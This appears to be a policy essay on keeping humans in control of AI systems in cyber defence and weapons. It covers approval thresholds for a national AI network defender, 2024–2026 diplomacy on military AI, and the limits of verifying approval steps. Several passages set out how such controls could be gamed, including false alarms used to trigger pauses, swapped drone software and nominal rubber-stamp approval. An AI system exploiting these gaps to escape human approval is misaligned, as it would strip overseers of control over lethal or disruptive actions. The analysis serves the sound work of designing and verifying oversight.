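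Suppose a country uses an AI system to defend its public networks. By law, the system may isolate an infected machine without approval, must ask before cutting off a hospital network, and may never strike abroad without a political decision. These rules roughly follow how much harm a mistake would do. Isolating the wrong laptop interrupts one person's work for an afternoon, whereas cutting off a hospital can delay urgent treatment and a strike abroad can start a conflict.

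The hospital rule is the hardest to get right, because acting too soon and acting too late are both serious mistakes. When the WannaCry malware spread in May 2017, it disrupted about 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. According to the National Audit Office, more than half of these had no machines locked by the malware. Some of them were disrupted because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Ireland had the opposite problem in 2021. Criminals spent eight weeks inside the health service's network before they encrypted it, and nobody properly investigated the early alerts. Recovery took about four months.

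Suppose malware infects five machines in a hospital at 3 a.m., and the number doubles every ten minutes if nothing stops it. About 14 machines are infected after 15 minutes, and 320 after an hour. An approval step is therefore reasonable if a duty officer and someone who knows which wards depend on the network can both answer within 15 minutes. If the officer does not answer and the law treats silence as consent, the system will in practice make the decisions at night. If silence means refusal, attackers will strike when the officer is least likely to answer, such as on Christmas Eve. A compromise would let the system block the hospital's links to other hospitals for 30 minutes while it waits for an answer, but leave the hospital's internal network running.

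Other cases fall on the boundaries between the rules:

| Case | Why it is unclear | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The infected machine controls a ventilator | It is one machine, but isolating it could kill a patient | Ask, using a list of critical machines that hospitals keep |
| The system isolates 300 of a hospital's 1,000 machines one at a time | The law permits each step, but together they close the hospital | Ask once the total reaches 5% |
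| A tax office shares a connection with ambulance dispatchers | Cutting off the office also cuts off the ambulances | Ask, unless engineers have confirmed that nothing critical uses the connection |
| The system blocks traffic from a foreign server | The block affects people abroad but happens at home | Act alone, with the block ending after a day |
| The system could delete malware from computers abroad | This helps their owners but alters machines in another country | Political decision |
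| Ministers approve a strike in advance, in case attacks resume | They decide before they know what has happened | New political decision |

In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled malware called Retadup and used it to make the malware delete itself from about 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. Few people would call this a strike. But if an AI system did the same thing on its own and the deletion crashed a foreign hospital's computers, that hospital's government might not accept that France had meant to help. The law should therefore define a strike by where the affected machines are and what happens to them, regardless of the purpose.

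Approving a strike in advance is a form of pre-delegation. Ministers choose the target and the condition for launching it, but the system determines whether that condition has been met, including who is behind the attack. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over in other countries, so the system might retaliate against a state that was itself a victim. For a strike to be a meaningful "political decision", ministers have to decide after an attack, once they have seen evidence about it.

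The arrangement would also need several of the other safeguards. Parliament could renew it every year, hospitals could practise working on paper, and auditors could sample alerts the system dismissed. A second AI system could look for isolations that seem unjustified.

A rival could still exploit the rules if it knew them. Attackers who learn that the system must ask before cutting off a hospital have a reason to enter through hospitals. If the system pauses for half an hour after isolating 200 machines, they can trigger the pause with 200 false alarms and give the real infection time to grow eightfold. Officials could have the pause block only large disconnections, so that the system can keep isolating single machines, much as traders could still enter and cancel orders during the 2010 trading pause. They could also keep the thresholds secret, but then the hospitals that depend on them could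 not object to them. A parliamentary committee could review the thresholds in confidence and object on the hospitals' behalf, if its members had enough technical help to understand them.

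## International agreements on human control

A country can set rules only for when its own AI systems need human approval, not a rival's. An agreement on human control would have to let each state keep its approval step without fearing that others have secretly dropped theirs.

The states would first have to describe the approval step precisely enough for both to recognise a breach. Each would then need some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the other was complying. In the stag hunt, a state keeps its approval step as long as it thinks the chance that its rival has dropped approval is below two-thirds. Suppose it puts that chance at 70%, and its observers then attend an exercise where the rival's drones fire only after an officer approves. Suppose also that a rival that still requires approval has a 90% chance of holding such an exercise, and one that has dropped approval has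 a 60% chance of staging it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the estimate falls to 61% and the state keeps its approval step. If a rival that had dropped approval were just as likely to stage the exercise as one that had kept it, the estimate would stay at 70%.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by dropping human approval even if it trusts its rival to keep it, so reassurance isn't enough. The agreement must also expose breaches quickly, so that a state that cheats gains little before the other side responds. A state that can switch its own weapons to autonomous mode within an hour can wait for proof of a breach before doing so. But if both sides keep that mode ready, one frightened leader can end the agreement within hours.

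States have agreed on much less than this:

| Text or outcome | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any way to check; any rule on warnings and advice |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems | Legal force |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Limits on what either side may delegate |
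| Shenzhen declaration, 19 November 2026 | Nuclear risk in general | Any mention of AI |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by an American account | A written text |
| Geneva conference, 21 November 2026 | Two more years of work on autonomous weapons | A decision on whether the result will bind |

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks (2026). The promise required little change, since neither government was known to be planning to give up that control. It may still be useful, because an official in either country who proposed an automated launch system would now have to explain why the government should break its promise. Russia, which has the Perimeter system, was not a party to the statement.

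The statement covers the decision itself, but not the steps that lead up to it or how much time and information the human gets. Suppose an AI system merges the data from every warning sensor, puts the chance of an attack at 97% and offers the president three responses. He has seven minutes to choose, and he and his advisers have seen only the system's output. If he picks one, the decision counts as human-controlled under the statement, although his approval may be nominal.

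Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the system that produced the 97%. Resolution 80/23 is also broader than the Biden–Xi statement, because it covers command and communication systems, which carry warnings up to leaders as well as orders down to missile crews. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a nuclear-armed state takes on no legal duty even if it votes for one.

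The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For example, states could promise never to launch on a warning from only one type of sensor, or to give the president's advisers a source of information that does not pass through the AI system. A rival could not easily confirm that either promise was being kept, but a government would have good reason to keep both, since a false alarm endangers its own country too.

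### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during consultations on trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who are mainly responsible for economic policy and do not command any weapons, led the two sides. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchange as candid and constructive.

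Xi then visited the White House, and the two governments published different accounts of what he and Donald Trump had agreed. According to War on the Rocks, the American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides later set the date for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

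Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, listed more procedural expectations: defining a "major risk", deciding which incidents each side must report and how fast, and giving more countries a voice.

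Deciding what to report may be difficult. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent read a Chinese clinic's records but damaged nothing, Triolo's threshold would require the US to notify Beijing, while Chan's probably would not. Governments would also need to learn of such incidents before they could report them, so Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules that make companies disclose them.

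A message sent through the channel might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, if it arrives in time and the other side believes it. But a state that attacked on purpose could also use the channel to blame its software. The channel also would not reveal whether a rival still requires human approval. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

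### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Full text* (2026). On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contains no commitment on AI and no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

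The claim that the summit produced a deal on military AI comes from Bessent, who was describing a separate meeting between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (both quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

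Under the narrow version, a general could approve a campaign on Monday and let software choose every target until Friday. The American attack on Iran in February 2026, including the strike on the school in Minab, would also have complied, because people ordered the operation. The broad version might rule out a ship's automatic gun, unless switching it on counts as human involvement. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from a Czech news site, also raises the question of whether a commander must confirm each attack or only the whole operation.

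VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. At present, the understanding gives Chinese and American generals little reason to change their estimates of what the other side's weapons do.

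Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. A human would still be involved in every decision made this way.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

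States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

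In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it should be legally binding. The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. It ended after four in the morning on 21 November, after delegates had argued for hours over a few words, including "negotiate". Some delegations objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference told the experts to "develop" an instrument instead ("elaborate" in other reports). The experts have two years, and will also recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol.

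The Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections over procedure had led the conference to cancel some formal sessions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

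The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the committee regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. InfoCom counts only about 100 states, perhaps because it is easier to support negotiating an "instrument" than binding rules.

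Even the Red Cross's proposal, which mainly concerns machines that seek out and attack people, would not require a person to approve every shot. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks drones, so it might remain lawful under restrictions on where and how Ukraine uses it. Treating these weapons differently seems sensible, since the case for delegation is strongest in defence against missiles and drones.

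Russia and the United States have long maintained that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It does require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise. If so, a ban might forbid a weapon that would have killed fewer bystanders than a tired soldier. The Red Cross replies that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult to comply with humanitarian law when using them.

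The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would get stronger rules, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia didn't join might similarly fail to reassure Russia's neighbours, though it could still reassure states whose rivals had joined.

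### What outsiders could check

Arms treaties often limit things that inspectors can count. New START, which expired in February 2026, capped American and Russian deployed warheads at 1,550 a side and gave each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors cannot count approval steps in the same way. Suppose a country agrees to prove that the drones at one of its bases fire only after a person approves:

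1. Its rival asks to read the software. The country refuses, because the code would also show the rival how to jam or deceive the drones.
2. A neutral laboratory reads the code instead and finds an approval step. But it doesn't know whether the drones run the program it has read.
3. The laboratory computes a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and checks it against 20 drones chosen at random. If the country has altered a tenth of the drones, this finds at least one of them 88% of the time. However, the country may keep other drones elsewhere, or load a different program the next morning.
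4. Even if the software never changes, an officer has to press the button. He may have orders to approve everything within two seconds, and nobody can inspect what he is thinking.

Better technology might help with the first three problems. The fourth would remain, since armies have trouble telling how carefully their own officers review a recommendation.

An unverified ban can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969 and did not restart it, because American leaders had decided that they did not need biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. A promise of human control over nuclear launch may hold for the same reason, but a promise to approve every drone strike is harder to trust,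 because an army that is losing would gain from breaking it.

States could still learn something from what they can see:

| What outsiders can observe | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Whether units wait for approval, and what their weapons do when jamming cuts the link | The army may follow other rules in war |
| Command arrangements | Whether there are enough operators and radio links for people to approve each strike | The operators may approve everything |
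| Physical separation | That nobody can strike before people have moved or connected something | It ends when forces go on alert |
| Records | Who approved a past strike, and how quickly | They show a click, and may appear only after an incident |

Evidence about a force's command arrangements can more easily show that it broke a promise of human control than that it kept one. If a force has 50 operators and each needs two minutes to approve a strike, they can approve at most 1,500 strikes an hour. If the force carries out 5,000 in an hour, people cannot have approved each one individually. But even a force with enough operators might be giving only nominal approval.

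Keeping a weapon's parts physically separate can guarantee people time to consider an attack, but it can't ensure that they use it. Analysts long believed that China kept most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Crews would need to bring the two together before a launch, and satellite images might show them doing it. An army could store drones and their explosives in separate buildings, or build the firing circuit so that it works only after someone inserts a part by hand. But Ukrainian units at the front could hardly store their explosives several kilometres from their drones.

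Records help most after something has gone wrong. Each country could publish a digital fingerprint of its daily log of approvals without publishing the log itself. If a drone later sank a fishing boat, the country could release that day's log, and its rival could confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was published, though not that it was accurate to begin with. If the log showed that an officer had approved the strike after three seconds, the two governments could argue about whether that was long enough.

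### Confidence-building measures

States that cannot verify each other's promises can still make accidents less likely through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing. According to War on the Rocks, that term fits the US–China plans better than "arms control" does, because the plans have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI.

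Most of the precedents come from the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 they agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. These agreements required each side to answer when the other called, but not to open its bases or trust the other's intentions.

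A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea seems especially relevant to uncrewed boats. It forbade American and Soviet ships to simulate attacks on each other, for example by aiming their guns. Rival navies could adopt a similar rule for autonomous vessels, requiring them to keep a minimum distance apart and to signal when no person is in control. Each navy can observe this behaviour from its own ships, so neither has to inspect any software.

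The navies could also agree to pause together, which is less risky than pausing alone. If both held fire for ten minutes after an unexplained shot and called each other, officers might learn that the boat that fired was shooting at a distress flare. A navy that planned a surprise attack could exploit the pause, so the agreement would probably have to let ships keep shooting down incoming missiles.

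States can easily abandon such measures. The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, commits European states, the United States and Canada to exchange information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. War on the Rocks argues that even a breach can be useful, because unexpected behaviour may give early warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later.
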